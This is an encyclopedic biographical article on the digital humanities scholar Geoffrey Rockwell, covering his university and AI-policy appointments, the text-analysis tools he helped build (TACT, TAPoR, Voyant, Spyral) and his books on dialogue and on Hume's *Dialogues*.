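# Geoffrey Rockwell: his career, text-analysis tools, books and views on AI

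## Education, university posts and AI appointments

Geoffrey Rockwell is a philosopher and digital humanities scholar at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, Canada, where he is a professor. Digital humanities, earlier called humanities computing, uses computers to study texts, history and culture, and also studies computing by humanistic methods. Scholars in the field know Rockwell mainly for Voyant Tools, a free web-based text-analysis program he developed with Stéfan Sinclair. Since 2024 he has also held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research appointment under the country's national AI strategy. He trained as a philosopher, and for much of his career he ran services for other researchers, first at a computing centre at McMaster University and then at a research institute at Alberta. He took on public roles in AI largely through the Alberta institute.

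### Toronto and McMaster

Rockwell studied philosophy at Haverford College in Pennsylvania from 1977 to 1982, when he took his BA. He then did an MA (1985–1987) and a PhD (1987–1995) in philosophy at the University of Toronto. These dates come from *Geoffrey Martin Rockwell*, a curriculum vitae that Ritsumeikan University in Japan posted with the programme of its November 2011 symposium on digital humanities. His thesis, "A Unity of Voices, A Definition of Philosophical Dialogue", grew into his first book. Dialogue is also the subject of the book on chatbots that he was writing when he received the AI chair.

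At Toronto he also worked as a Senior Instructional Technology Specialist, helping the university teach with computers. One of his earliest publications, a 1992 article with Joan Cherry and James Turner, is closer to that work than to his philosophy doctorate. It covers the user interface of a campus information system built from linked pages and media.

In 1994, a year before he finished his PhD, Rockwell moved to McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario. He stayed until 2008 and directed the Humanities Media and Computing Centre for the first ten years, according to the University of Alberta's *Rockwell*, a biography from a 2014 online conference. Centres of this kind were service units that typically ran an arts faculty's computer and language labs, helped instructors put course material on screen, and gave historians or literary scholars access to programmers and servers their departments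 lacked. Directors often did research as well. Rockwell published several papers with John Bradley in the later 1990s on software for exploring texts, and later led TAPoR, the Text Analysis Portal for Research. In 2006 he published a short account of humanities computing at McMaster as his part of a chapter on the past and possible future of such centres in Canada.

His other large task at McMaster was leading the development of an undergraduate degree programme in multimedia, with money from the Ontario Access To Opportunities Program, a provincial fund. He also wrote a chapter with Andrew Mactavish on multimedia education in the arts and humanities.

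Running a centre and building software do not fit easily into a system that promotes professors for books and articles, and Rockwell wrote about this problem. He was the main author of a 2002 report on a questionnaire about the credibility of electronic publishing, and by 2011 *Profession*, a journal of the Modern Language Association, had accepted his article on how to evaluate digital media as scholarship.

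### Alberta and the Kule Institute

Rockwell has been a professor at the University of Alberta since 2008. In 2014 he was Professor of Philosophy and Humanities Computing, and he is now Professor of Philosophy and Digital Humanities, a change that follows the renaming of the field. His university directory page lists him under both Philosophy and Media Tech Studies. He teaches in the master's programme in digital humanities, where his courses have covered the theory of the field, big data and text analysis, and information ethics.

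By 2011 he was directing the Canadian Institute for Research Computing in the Arts, a unit at Alberta. That post came with a seat on the administrative board of the Kule Institute for Advanced Study (KIAS), according to the KIAS *Annual Report 2011-2012*. KIAS opened in 2010 with an endowment from Peter and Doris Kule, philanthropists with a strong interest in Ukrainian culture. It supports research in the social sciences, humanities and arts, mostly through grants to teams that cross departments. It gave out $2,963,846 in its first ten years, according to its *2020-2021 Annual Report*. Its largest grants in those years were up to $100,000 over three years, while a research team could get up to $7,500 and the organisers of a workshop or conference up to $2,000.

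Rockwell became director in 2012. The founding director, Jerry Varsava, wrote a farewell message on 29 June that year, at the end of a two-year term. Rockwell served two terms and took a half-year break in each. Patricia Demers stood in for him from January 2016 and Natalie Loveless from January 2020.

Rockwell's directorship of the Kule Institute for Advanced Study most probably ended in 2023, after about eleven years. His biographies do not give an end date, and some still call him director. He was still director in the institute's *2021 - 2022 Annual Report*, which staff prepared before September 2022. In the *2023-2024 Annual Report*, his successor, Michael O'Driscoll, a professor of English and film studies, looked back on his first year in the job and referred to Rockwell as the former director.

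Some of the institute's work in those years reflects his background in computing. It began experimenting with online conferences in 2013, seven years before the pandemic made them common, and the series led to an edited volume on sustainable research. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, KIAS and other Alberta units founded the Ukraine Archives Rescue Team, which supplied scanners and free digital storage to archives and scholars whose files were in danger. A companion fund for displaced Ukrainian scholars and students drew on $529,000 that the partner units had redirected from other uses.

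His author biography at The Conversation, a news site for articles by academics, lists him as president of both the Canadian Society for Digital Humanities and the Western Humanities Alliance. It doesn't date the presidencies, but it mentions a 2017 award and describes him as director of KIAS, so he must have held both at once at some time between 2017 and about 2023. The Canadian society gave him and a team its Outstanding Contribution Award in 2014, and Alberta's Faculty of Graduate Studies and Research gave him a "Great Supervisor" award in 2018, according to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Rockwell* page. His later prizes with Sinclair were for Voyant.

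### From the institute to AI

Rockwell was writing about the ethics of data before KIAS took up AI, and published on the subject with the computer scientist Bettina Berendt in 2015 and 2017. The institute added money, partners and a public platform, and the timing was good. In 2017 the federal government had launched a national AI strategy that made Edmonton one of three research hubs. A forum in Montreal in November 2017 had helped to shape a declaration on responsible AI, and in May 2018 the organisation Access Now ran a forum in Toronto that launched another, on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning. Edmonton had strong computer scientists, but Rockwell and his co-editors at the journal that later published the conference papers thought the city had no matching discussion of the social effects of the scientists' work.

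KIAS held its conference on AI, ethics and society in May 2019. Bielby, Fischer and Rockwell (2020), in *Introduction to AI, Ethics & Society*, described the aim as bringing humanists and social scientists into a discussion that had until recently been limited to technologists. The partners were the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), the Edmonton hub of the national strategy; the bank ATB Financial; and Compute Canada, a provider of research computing. The engineers' association IEEE and the International Center for Information Ethics provided international support. The organisers wanted to encourage innovation that would be "open, safe and beneficial to all Canadians", so the conference was meant more to shape AI development than to resist it.

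Some speakers asked more basic questions. Rockwell wrote a short report on the event, *AI, Ethics and Society*, which the site Digital Humanities Now carried. He recalled that Reuben Quinn, whose grandfather signed Treaty 6 (the agreement between the Crown and First Nations that covers Edmonton), opened by asking what it means to label things. Labelling is the routine first step in preparing data to train many AI systems. Kim TallBear asked how people want an encounter with other intelligences to go, given how badly earlier encounters with other peoples had gone.

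The papers appeared in the *International Review of Information Ethics*, which KIAS had just begun to host. Rafael Capurro founded the journal, which ran from 2004 to 2017 and relaunched at Alberta in the spring of 2020 with Rockwell as assistant editor and liaison to the university. Volume 28, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and Society*, came out on 15 June 2020 with ten articles, most of them concerned more with working practice than with speculation about future machines. Jinnie Shin, Okan Bulut and Mark Gierl studied how Canadian data scientists develop trustworthy systems. Jill Clayton and Scott Sibbald wrote as privacy regulators who had watched large information-sharing projects fail because nobody had consulted the public or arranged independent oversight. Berendt proposed "ethics pen-testing", modelled on hiring people to break into a computer system to find its weak points. Her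 method looks for weak points in claims that an AI project serves the common good, and she tried it on autonomous cars.

Volume 29 of the International Review of Information Ethics, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and Society*, appeared in March 2021 with nine more articles and an editorial by Rockwell. Some of its papers continued the 2019 conference. Others came from an online conference on AI and access to information that KIAS organised in September 2020 with the information-ethics centre and a UNESCO working group. (The institute's annual report dates the event to 8 September, but the event marked the International Day for Universal Access to Information, which falls on the 28th.) The topics ranged more widely than in the first volume, from automatic detection of hate speech to children's rights and whether an AI system could be owed moral duties. Bielby and Fischer, in *Introduction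 to AI, Ethics & Society*, Part 2, criticised industry more sharply than the first introduction had. They wrote that companies with no history in ethics had produced AI guidelines seemingly overnight because their reputations now depended on having some. They argued for education and a broader "culture" of AI ethics among the public, which a list of principles could not provide.

Meanwhile, in December 2019, the university had approved its own programme, AI4Society (also written AI for Society), as one of its "signature areas", fields in which it wants departments to teach and do research together. Eleni Stroulia, a computing scientist, became director and Rockwell associate director. The pandemic forced them to cancel a launch planned for April 2020, and the formal opening took place online in September. In the University of Alberta's *Introducing the AI4Society Signature Area* (2020), Rockwell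 described it as an "incubator" for teaching and research projects and saw his own part as building a network for colleagues who lacked the connections that he and Stroulia already had. His example was an agreement between KIAS and the Alberta Teachers' Association for a pilot study of how AI might affect teachers' work. He said that demand from companies and community groups was so high that the programme risked taking on too many partnerships and having no time left for research.

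*The Ethics of Datafication and AI*, Linnaeus University's announcement of a webinar Rockwell gave in 2021, lists him as both director of KIAS and associate director of AI for Society. His own university's current directory entry mentions neither post.

### The Canada CIFAR AI Chair

Amii, a partner in the 2019 conference, introduced Rockwell as one of its newest Fellows on 4 December 2023. He became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair on 13 February 2024.

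The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) runs the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy with federal funding. The strategy began in 2017, mainly to recruit AI researchers to Canada and keep those already there, and the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs are its chief means of doing so. Each chair belongs to one of three national institutes (Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto), and the holder remains a university professor. Rockwell was one of five new chairs, added to more than 120 earlier appointments (Sandusky, 2024, *CIFAR welcomes five new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*). On the same day, CIFAR renewed three chairs from its first cohort, appointed in 2018. If Rockwell's term is about as long as theirs, it will come up for renewal around 2029.

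CIFAR appointed Rockwell, a philosopher who works on texts, to a chair in its programme for keeping AI talent in Canada. In the University of Alberta's *Leading researcher aims to create a meeting of minds between human and artificial intelligence* (2024), he explained the appointment by saying that CIFAR had changed its idea of the field. The chairs had gone to computer scientists for the first couple of years, he said, and the programme was now expanding to "everything from ethics to biology to Indigeneity".

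His own cohort only partly supports this. The other four appointees worked on the mathematics of machine learning, language technology for under-resourced languages, reliable AI for medicine, and probabilistic modelling. All four were technical researchers, though some had social aims, and Rockwell was the only appointee from the humanities. The wider programme had at least one other non-technical chairholder by early 2025, Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal who works on AI regulation.

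### The CAISI Research Council

Régis and Rockwell now serve together on a second body, the Research Council of the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) Research Program at CIFAR. The federal government launched CAISI in November 2024, and CIFAR announced the council's members on 3 February 2025. The programme's research is meant to improve understanding of the risks of advanced AI systems and Canada's ability to detect and reduce them. Brooks (2025), in *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership*, described the council's task as advising CIFAR on how to deliver the programme. The council has no power to regulate AI companies.

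It began with eleven members. Régis and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who works on security and privacy in machine learning, direct the programme and lead its scientific work. Mathias Lécuyer of the University of British Columbia, Sheila McIlraith of Toronto and Reihaneh Rabbany of McGill are also professors of computer science. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of Amii, Deval Pandya of Vector and Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila are executives at the three national institutes. Joel Martin comes from the National Research Council, the federal research agency, and Elissa Strome heads the national AI strategy at CIFAR. Rockwell is the only humanities professor among the members.

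The programme's first awards came in June 2025. CIFAR gave ten "Catalyst Grants" of $100,000 each, a million dollars in all, for projects of one year with support for up to two postdoctoral researchers apiece. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, described the projects, and most of them set out to build technical tools:

- Yoshua Bengio is working on ways to infer the hidden reasons behind what a large language model produces (an AI system trained on very large amounts of text, of the kind behind chatbots), with a monitor for AI agents as the eventual goal.
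- Matthew Taylor and Brian McQuinn are developing a system, with human experts involved in its training, to detect foreign interference in domestic politics.
- Alán Aspuru-Guzik is designing safeguards for chemistry laboratories that run themselves, including a recorder like the black box of an aeroplane.
- Gillian Hadfield is using debate between AI agents to improve how they reason about norms. This is a contribution to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, and it draws on economics and political science as well as computing.

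McIlraith, a council member, leads another of the ten, on formal rules for limiting the risks of AI agents. Rockwell leads none of them. In November 2025 CIFAR added research networks on synthetic evidence in the legal system and on linguistic inequality. Both subjects are closer to the humanities than most of the first grants, since they concern which records courts can trust and whose languages AI systems handle well.

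Rockwell still held both appointments in mid-2026. Amii's *Geoffrey Rockwell* profile listed the chair and the council seat in May, and CIFAR still listed him among its chairs in July.

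## The text-analysis tools, from McMaster to Voyant

Rockwell was designing software for reading texts nearly thirty years before he received the AI chair. All of it builds on the concordance, which lists every occurrence of a word along with the words around it. Scholars compiled concordances to the Bible by hand for centuries, but less revered books usually had none.

A computer can produce and re-sort the concordance entries for any word in a digital text within moments. If a reader looks up "reason" in a long novel and sorts the lines by the next word, all the instances of "reason to" appear together, as do those of "reason for", so the reader can see a habit of phrasing that was spread over 300 pages. The Concordance Explorer from LADAL (2026), a language-technology laboratory at the University of Queensland, still works this way. Computers can also count words, which helps researchers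 compare texts that nobody has time to read side by side.

### TACTweb and Eye-ConTact

Rockwell's early tools grew out of TACT, a program that John Bradley and Lidio Presutti began developing at the University of Toronto in 1984. Earlier programs ran on mainframes, where the user submitted a job and examined the results afterwards. TACT ran on a personal computer and answered queries interactively. But each user needed a suitable machine, a copy of the program and a database made from the text.

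TACTweb, which dates from 1995, put TACT on the web. It could search only databases that someone had already prepared with TACT's own tools. Anyone with a browser could then fill in a form, type a query and choose a kind of display. The program sent back a web page, such as a concordance with links from its lines to the pages of the text. On their demonstration site, which included a tutorial for undergraduates, Bradley and Rockwell credited the software to Bradley and the instructional design to both of them, with Rockwell first. Users didn't have to install anything, but they had to learn TACT's query language and couldn't add their own texts.

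In *Eye-ConTact*, Rockwell and Bradley (1998) made three complaints about TACT, which they had used to study a work by David Hume. Only the owners of the code could extend the program. It kept no record of the user's steps, so a researcher might save a result and forget within months how they had reached it. It also offered no way to share an analysis so that sceptical colleagues could try it themselves.

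They designed Eye-ConTact to deal with all three. They modelled it on software that scientists used to turn data into pictures, such as an image of the air flowing over a wing. Patricia Monger, a visualization specialist at McMaster, programmed the main framework. The user dragged icons onto the screen, each standing for one operation on the text, and joined them into a flow chart. Running the chart produced the results, and the user could keep the chart as a record and add comments to it. Monger and Rockwell explained in *Seeing the text* (1999) that a researcher could then repeat the study on another text or change the analysis.

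Rockwell and Bradley admitted that the design was hard for beginners. A newcomer had to draw a chart before seeing anything, whereas an interactive tool could open with a word list, a concordance and the full text ready to click. They described Eye-ConTact as a crude prototype. They also hoped to let researchers publish online papers with working search forms, which Voyant later made possible.

### TAPoR

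TAPoR, the portal project Rockwell led, was much larger. In 2002 the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which pays for research facilities with federal money, funded six universities to build it. The money paid for local laboratories and servers, and for a shared website, the portal. The portal was meant to bring together tools, texts, news and training from across the network. Visitors could try a tool straight away, or open an account to list the texts they wanted to study and their favourite tools.

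The portal didn't last in that form. In the conference paper *Voyant as Infrastructure*, Rockwell (2024) explained that it was too complicated and relied on web services at other institutions that weren't stable enough. He concluded that bringing every relevant service together was too ambitious for a small humanities project to maintain.

The team split the portal in two. TAPoR became a catalogue, now housed at Alberta. Each tool has a page with a short description, its authors, a screenshot, and users' ratings and comments. Visitors can also browse recommended lists and find snippets of code. The team moved the analysis tools into Voyant and hosted them on a server it controlled.

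### How Voyant works

Voyant's opening screen avoids the difficulty that beginners had with Eye-ConTact, since the displays appear as soon as there is a text to analyse. George Mason University lists the default panels as a word cloud, a reader for the full text, a line graph, an overview and a concordance. An analysis typically goes through these steps:

1. The user pastes in some text, gives web addresses or uploads files, which can be plain text, web pages, PDFs or Word documents. Together they make up the corpus, the collection of texts under study.
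2. Voyant splits the corpus into words, broadly at spaces and punctuation marks.
3. It leaves very common words such as "the" and "of" out of the word cloud and similar displays. The user can edit this "stoplist". SFU Library, at Simon Fraser University, gives the example of adding an interviewer's name so that it doesn't affect the analysis of an interview.
4. It counts the words and draws the commonest ones as a cloud, with larger type for more frequent words.
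5. It plots a chosen word on a line graph. For a single text, the graph shows how often the word occurs in successive stretches of equal length.
6. The concordance panel lists each occurrence in context, and the user can go from there to the passage in the full text.
7. To publish a result, the user copies a short piece of web code into an article or blog. Readers then get a working panel in which they can search for other words.

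Counts need care when texts differ in length. Take two political pamphlets, with figures invented for this example. The first has 20,000 words and uses "liberty" 40 times. The second has 60,000 words and uses it 60 times. Dividing each count by the length of the text and multiplying by a million gives the rate:

- First pamphlet: 40 ÷ 20,000 × 1,000,000 = 2,000 per million words
- Second pamphlet: 60 ÷ 60,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 per million words

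The second pamphlet has more occurrences, but it uses the word half as often.

A reader can't tell from either rate what the authors thought of liberty. The first author might use the word only to mock it, or might quote an opponent for three pages and never mention it again. The second might defend the same idea but call it "freedom", which a count of "liberty" would miss. Voyant's line graph would show that the uses fell within three pages, and a reader of the concordance would probably notice the mockery. But to find "freedom", the reader has to think of it or spot it in the word list.

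Sinclair and Rockwell advise users to treat the analysis as a conversation with the text. In a passage reproduced in *Text Analysis in a Nutshell*, they suggest that users ask which words they would expect to find and which ones in the word cloud look out of place.

### Who made Voyant, and when

Stéfan Sinclair was the principal designer and programmer. He was a scholar of French literature who wrote a program called HyperPo for his doctorate. He completed the degree at Queen's University in Ontario in 2000, with a thesis on Georges Perec's *La Disparition*, a novel without the letter "e". HyperPo already ran in a browser, accepted the user's own texts and showed them in several linked panels. It worked poorly with anything much larger than a book, and it became hard to maintain. Sinclair moved to McMaster in 2004, where he worked with Rockwell on TAPoR.

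Rockwell co-led the project, and Voyant took over the tools of the portal he had directed. The published credits attribute particular components to several other people but not to him. Voyant Tools' *About* credits Andrew MacDonald, a programmer on the team since 2008, with the word cloud and several other displays. Cyril Briquet, a postdoctoral fellow in 2010 and 2011, worked on the software that processes texts on the server. Milena Radzikowska created the current graphic design, and volunteers translated the interface.

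Rockwell said in the University of Alberta's *Advancing digital literacy in an era of big data* (2017) that he and Sinclair worked in a cycle of building tools, watching how others used them, trying them on their own research and writing about the results. He described his graduate training as "very solitary, meditative" by comparison.

Sources disagree about when Voyant was released. The Alliance of Digital Humanities Organizations, the field's international umbrella body, gives 2003 in *Zampolli Prize Awarded to Voyant Tools* (2022). *DSC #6* gives 2016; it is by the Data-Sitters Club, a group of scholars who teach digital methods through a series of children's novels. The 2003 date probably refers to one of Voyant's predecessors, since Sinclair and Rockwell were not yet at the same university. The 2016 date is that of version 2.0, a complete rewrite.

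Conference records help to date Voyant. In 2010, Sinclair and Rockwell offered a workshop in London, *Introduction to Text Analysis Using JiTR and Voyeur*, on the program they then called Voyeur. *Introduction to Text Analysis With Voyeur Tools* (Sinclair and Rockwell, 2011) still used that name, so the change to Voyant came in 2011 or later. *Voyant Tools 2.0* (Sinclair and Rockwell, 2015) described that year's workshop as the seventh in a row. If they held one a year, the program was in use by 2009.

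### How many people use it

The developers and their universities have published several figures for Voyant's use:

| Date | Reported use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nearly 50,000 visits and about 750,000 tool calls a month | Sinclair and Rockwell |
| October 2016 | 81,686 page views from 156 countries and 1,173,252 tool calls, on the main server | Sinclair and Rockwell |
| 2017 | Up to a million hits a month and 200,000 visitors a year | University of Alberta |
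| 2024 | More than 200,000 users in the previous year, on the main server | Rockwell |

Voyant's yearly audience seems to have been about the same size in 2024 as in 2017, although the two figures may not count people in the same way. Both probably understate the total, because groups in France, Germany and Italy have run Voyant on their own servers and other researchers have downloaded it. The number of tool calls, however, exaggerates how much people use Voyant. The October 2016 figures work out at about 14 calls per page view, probably because loading one corpus starts several panels at once.

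Page views show that people in many countries open Voyant, but not that anyone learned something about a text. Voyant is very popular in teaching, and a class of thirty students following the same worksheet can produce hundreds of views without a new finding. Teaching is a real use, and Rockwell values it, but classroom use isn't evidence about research.

Published studies are better evidence of Voyant's use. Kenton Rambsy used it in 2016 to compare short fiction by Zora Neale Hurston and Richard Wright, and Inocencio Maramba and colleagues used it in 2015 to analyze patients' comments from a survey of primary care. Counting such studies would underestimate how much Voyant is used because, according to Voyant Tools, scholars cite the texts and ideas they use much more readily than the software.

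The Canadian Society for Digital Humanities gave its Outstanding Contribution Award in 2017 to Voyant 2.0 and its companion book, *Hermeneutica*, according to the University of Alberta. *Remembering Professor Stéfan Sinclair (1972-2020)* (Rockwell, Brown and Sinatra, 2020) mentions only the book as the winner. In 2022, Voyant itself became the fourth winner of the Antonio Zampolli Prize, which ADHO awards every three years for a singular achievement in digital humanities. In its citation, ADHO praised Voyant's contribution to teaching and infrastructure as well as to research. Rockwell, who was president of the Canadian society at the time, was to accept the £1,000 prize on behalf of Sinclair and the team.

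### Criticism and upkeep

Some criticism of Voyant concerns how it splits texts into words. In July 2026 a writer for the Margery Somers Foster Center at Rutgers University described using it to chart where the books in a library collection had been published. Voyant treated "United States" as two separate words. Joining them with an underscore solved the problem, but the work on more than 1,000 titles was taking longer than planned, and the writer looked for another program. Anyone who counts names or set phrases will have the same problem. Version 2.0 can search for phrases, which helps users who already know which ones matter.

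A broader objection is that charts make an interpretation look like a fact. Rockwell raised it himself in 2024, writing that people tend to take visualizations for an objective "God's eye view". He presented Voyant as an attempt to do better, because it gives the public tools that would otherwise belong to companies and data scientists. Wider access lets more people check a chart but doesn't make them more likely to doubt it. Voyant addresses the objection more directly by linking each graph to the passages behind it, though this only helps if users follow the links.

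Rockwell also conceded that the team had lacked the resources to make Voyant accessible, presumably to people with disabilities. Parts of the underlying software needed replacing too.

Sinclair died in August 2020. Rockwell has led the project since then, with MacDonald as principal programmer and support from Cecily Raynor at McGill. In 2021 the code moved from Sinclair's personal repository to the team's. At the field's 2024 conference Rockwell launched the Voyant Consortium. Anyone can join for free, and its board is meant to represent scholars around the world. Among other things, he hoped it would lead to a version of Voyant that could run from a memory stick in places with poor infrastructure.

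The team also finished Spyral, an extension that Sinclair had worked on with MacDonald. Users write notebooks in which working Voyant panels alternate with commentary and optional JavaScript code. Other people can open a notebook, follow the analysis and change it. Spyral does much of what Rockwell and Bradley asked for in 1998, when they called for a tool that records and shares the steps of an analysis. Beginners can start in Voyant and export a result to a notebook later, without first drawing a chart.

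Rockwell (2025), in *Alert*, warned users in June that stored texts were overflowing Voyant's server. On 15 August the team would permanently delete every corpus that nobody had opened for more than a year. Users could save a corpus by opening it and clicking a few buttons. The policy is reasonable for a free service, but it weakens one of Voyant's attractions for scholars. An article that nobody has read for a year could lose the data behind its Voyant panels, and a later reader could no longer check the result unless the author had kept the texts. Rockwell said the team planned to let consortium members mark a corpus as permanent.

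As of mid-2026, Voyant does not appear to have a built-in large language model. Its published list of components includes none, though the list is undated and may not be current. The Rutgers writer said that Voyant isn't an AI tool. By a broader definition it contains some AI, since it uses an older machine-learning toolkit to group words into topics and Stanford software to pick out names.

Other scholars in the field have moved towards language models. The programme for a conference held in Sinclair's memory in Montreal in September 2025 included several papers on them (CRIHN, 2025). Rockwell's paper there was about replication in Spyral. The following April, Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026) featured LLMbench, a separate tool that, like Voyant, runs in a browser. Readers can use it to closely compare the outputs of language models, using the probabilities that the models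 assigned to their words.

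## The books on dialogue, interpretation and making

Sinclair and Rockwell's advice to treat text analysis as a conversation fits Rockwell's much older interest in philosophical dialogue, the subject of his first book. From graduate school until 2016, he also tried out software on one of the works the book covers, David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*.

### What a dialogue can do

In *Defining Dialogue*, Rockwell (2003) traced dialogue from Socrates's talk in Athens through the written works of Plato, Cicero, Lucian, Valla, Hume and Heidegger to conversation on the internet. He defined dialogue as a unity of diverse voices, drawing on the Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin. For the diversity he relied on Sperone Speroni, an Italian Renaissance writer who compared dialogue to comedy because each character has different things to say and a different way of saying them.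 The voices form a unity because one author has arranged them for an audience. The characters seem to address each other, but the author wrote the conversation for readers to overhear and stays out of it, so readers have to judge between the characters for themselves.

A treatise can also survey several positions, but in one voice, and it normally says which is right. Rockwell thought dialogue well suited to showing how people discuss ideas and how a speaker's position fits their character. Plato does both in the *Phaedrus*. Phaedrus reads out a speech by Lysias, who argues that it is better to favour a suitor who is not in love than one who is. Socrates gives a better speech on the same side, is ashamed of it, and gives another in praise of love. Then he turns to questioning Phaedrus. A treatise could state Plato's view of love in a page, but readers of the dialogue go along with Socrates's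 first speech and then watch him take it back, which shows them how easily a good speaker can win them over.

Berneval's *On Rockwell on Dialogue* (2008), which draws on a reading of the thesis behind the book, sums up how a successful dialogue teaches. A reader of the dialogue comes close to identifying with the questioner, or with the person the questioner humiliates, then breaks away and leaves the bad reasoning behind. Berneval objected that this account assumes someone reading alone and does not explain rereading. Rereading is a difficulty with Plato because his readers often know from the start who will lose. Berneval suggested that they might choose to play along.

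Rockwell described dialogue as chiefly about "the culture of thoughtful conversation". If so, the form should do well when thinkers inquire largely by talking, and badly when they work alone and publish results. The writers he studied seem to fit, since Cicero and Hume both belonged to circles of friends who argued about philosophy. But he chose them because they wrote dialogues, so they can't show how the form fared in other periods. He thought the internet had made dialogue a more fitting genre to study than ever.

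Hume's *Dialogues* leave the reader with more to work out than most dialogues do. A student, Pamphilus, reports a conversation about God between Philo, a sceptic; Cleanthes, who argues from the order of nature to a designer; and Demea, who is strictly orthodox. Hume never speaks in his own person, and he had reason to hide his views because he feared the reaction to Philo's attacks on proofs of God's existence. He withheld the work during his lifetime for the same reason, and his nephew had it published in 1779. In *‘For Here the Author is Annihilated’*, Dancy quotes Hume's remark, made shortly before his death, that nothing could be "more cautiously and more artfully written".

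### *Hermeneutica* and its live panels

In his 2003 article "What is Text Analysis, Really?", Rockwell argued that text-analysis tools turn old texts into new ones that a reader then has to interpret. A conference panel in Tübingen, *Reconceiving Text Analysis*, had asked whether searching and word counts could be part of a "hermeneutics of play" (hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation).

Rockwell and Sinclair (2016), in *Hermeneutica*, developed both ideas at length. They used the title word for interactive tools that help with interpretation, and in particular for the small Voyant panels that an author can place inside an essay. (A university page dates the book to 2022, probably because MIT Press issued the paperback that June.)

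The book has eleven chapters. Four, called interludes, apply Voyant to particular texts and are online with working panels. The others cover the history and theory of the method. The first chapter opens with Descartes thinking alone in a heated room, a picture of scholarship that the authors want to replace with shared work. In the first interlude, they traced the use of "humanities computing" and "digital humanities" between 1987 and 2008 on Humanist, an email list for the field. In the second, they compared speeches on race that Barack Obama and his former pastor, Jeremiah Wright, gave in 2008. Obama kept returning to "time" and Wright to the pair "different" and "deficient". The authors concluded that Obama, as a candidate, was directing attention to what the country had in common, while Wright wanted his listeners to see difference without taking it for deficiency.

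Mayer (2017), in *Hermeneutica, une expérience numérique de l’interprétation*, admired how the book joins theory to practice but doubted some of these inferences. Her main example was Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. Its most frequent word in Voyant is "man", with 131 occurrences, and the authors took this as a clue that the novel is about man's relation to his technological creations. Mayer asked whether frequent words reveal a theme at all, and what such a method leaves for the reader's imagination. Her doubt is reasonable, because the count includes every "old man" and "young man" in the story. The authors would also have needed the word's rate in other novels of the time to show that 131 is a lot.

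Others valued the book mainly because newcomers could use it. The conference paper *Scaffolded Hermeneutica for Literary Scholars with Novice Technical Skills* called the book and Voyant the field's best chance of growth because they were the most accessible to outsiders, though not the most advanced. Demonstrations turned into play sessions in which scholars kept asking for more words on the chart.

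### Counting scepticism in Hume

The last interlude is about Hume's *Dialogues*, and its live version is on the Voyant Tools site. Sinclair and Rockwell wanted to see what they could learn through text analysis about scepticism in a book whose author never says what he thinks. They took the free Project Gutenberg text, checked their quotations against a printed edition, and tagged each speech with its speaker. They could then split the book by part or by character and load it into Voyant either way.

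They began by assuming that the character who talks most has the author's backing:

| Character | Words spoken | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Philo | 23,085 | 66.8% |
| Cleanthes | 7,455 | 21.6% |
| Demea | 3,998 | 11.6% |

In Hume's Dialogues, Philo speaks more than three times as many words as Cleanthes, and a graph the authors made with their own code showed him dominating the last two parts. On their assumption, Hume sides with Philo, the sceptic. But in the last part Philo declares that nobody has a deeper sense of religion than he does, and Pamphilus, the narrator, ends by judging Cleanthes nearest to the truth. The authors concluded that the tools show where the characters speak and how much, but a reader has to work out what the speeches mean.

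They then traced the theme by searching for "sceptic", "skeptic" and related words, which were most prominent in the first three parts. Cleanthes uses them more than Philo does, relative to how much each talks. Using the concordance, they found an early passage in which Cleanthes says that when the company breaks up, they will see whether Philo leaves by the door or the window. They also found "ridiculous", "pretended" and "conduct" near "scepticism" in Cleanthes's speeches. He complains about how sceptics behave and hardly engages with their reasoning. At the end of Part 3 he tells Philo that his inquisitive temper suppresses his good sense. Philo is embarrassed and hesitates, and Demea changes the subject.

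Sinclair and Rockwell read the rest of the book as Philo's reply. He can't refute the charge of being unreasonable company by argument, so he answers it by being good company. He takes apart one proof of God's existence after another, then politely backs down in his friend's house, in front of his friend's student. On this reading, the reversal is consistent with his scepticism, because a thorough sceptic also doubts scepticism.

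They found some support in a chart that places parts with similar vocabulary near each other. The opening letter, Part 1 and Part 12 fell close together, along with words such as "scepticism" and "religion". Philo closes by recommending scepticism to Pamphilus as the first step towards sound Christian belief, so the book both begins and ends with the student's education.

The reading is persuasive, but the counts don't prove it. Many interpreters think Hume added the reversal to protect himself, which is consistent with every figure above. The analysis usefully drew attention to Cleanthes's rudeness and Philo's silence. The authors conceded that a close reader might have noticed both anyway, but said they had found the turning point through text analysis. That claim is hard to check, because they say in a note to the chapter that its story of the research is a fiction about how one could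 proceed, not a transcript of what they did.

The research had begun in the 1990s with John Bradley. In the interview *Trading Stories* (Rockwell and Nyhan, 2012), Rockwell recalled how he used to roll his chair into Bradley's cubicle at the University of Toronto's computing service at lunch to talk about text analysis. Rockwell and Bradley chose Hume because Rockwell's thesis was on dialogue. They presented computer visualizations of the *Dialogues* in *Watching Scepticism* (Rockwell and Bradley, 1995) at a conference in Santa Barbara, and the paper came out in print in 1996. Rockwell believed they had given the first paper on visualization in the digital humanities, though he wasn't sure which one it was and said computer scientists at Waterloo had worked on visualization earlier in their own field.

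So the text, the theme and the use of pictures all date from twenty years before *Hermeneutica*. The biggest change was that readers could check more of the work. With TACT, Rockwell and Bradley could share their work with colleagues only by giving them the whole software environment. Readers of the later study can open the corpus, already divided by speaker, and look at every passage in which Cleanthes talks about scepticism.

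Rockwell and Sinclair held throughout that computers assist interpretation but don't replace it. Somebody has to turn a question about a theme into a list of words before the program can do anything, and somebody has to decide what the result means. They also thought that software and ordinary reading distort a text in different ways, so each can catch the other's errors. They added that computers were not very good at finding meaning and might never match people at detecting irony. That part has dated, since large language models now readily explain the irony in a passage, though a reader still has to check the explanation against the text.

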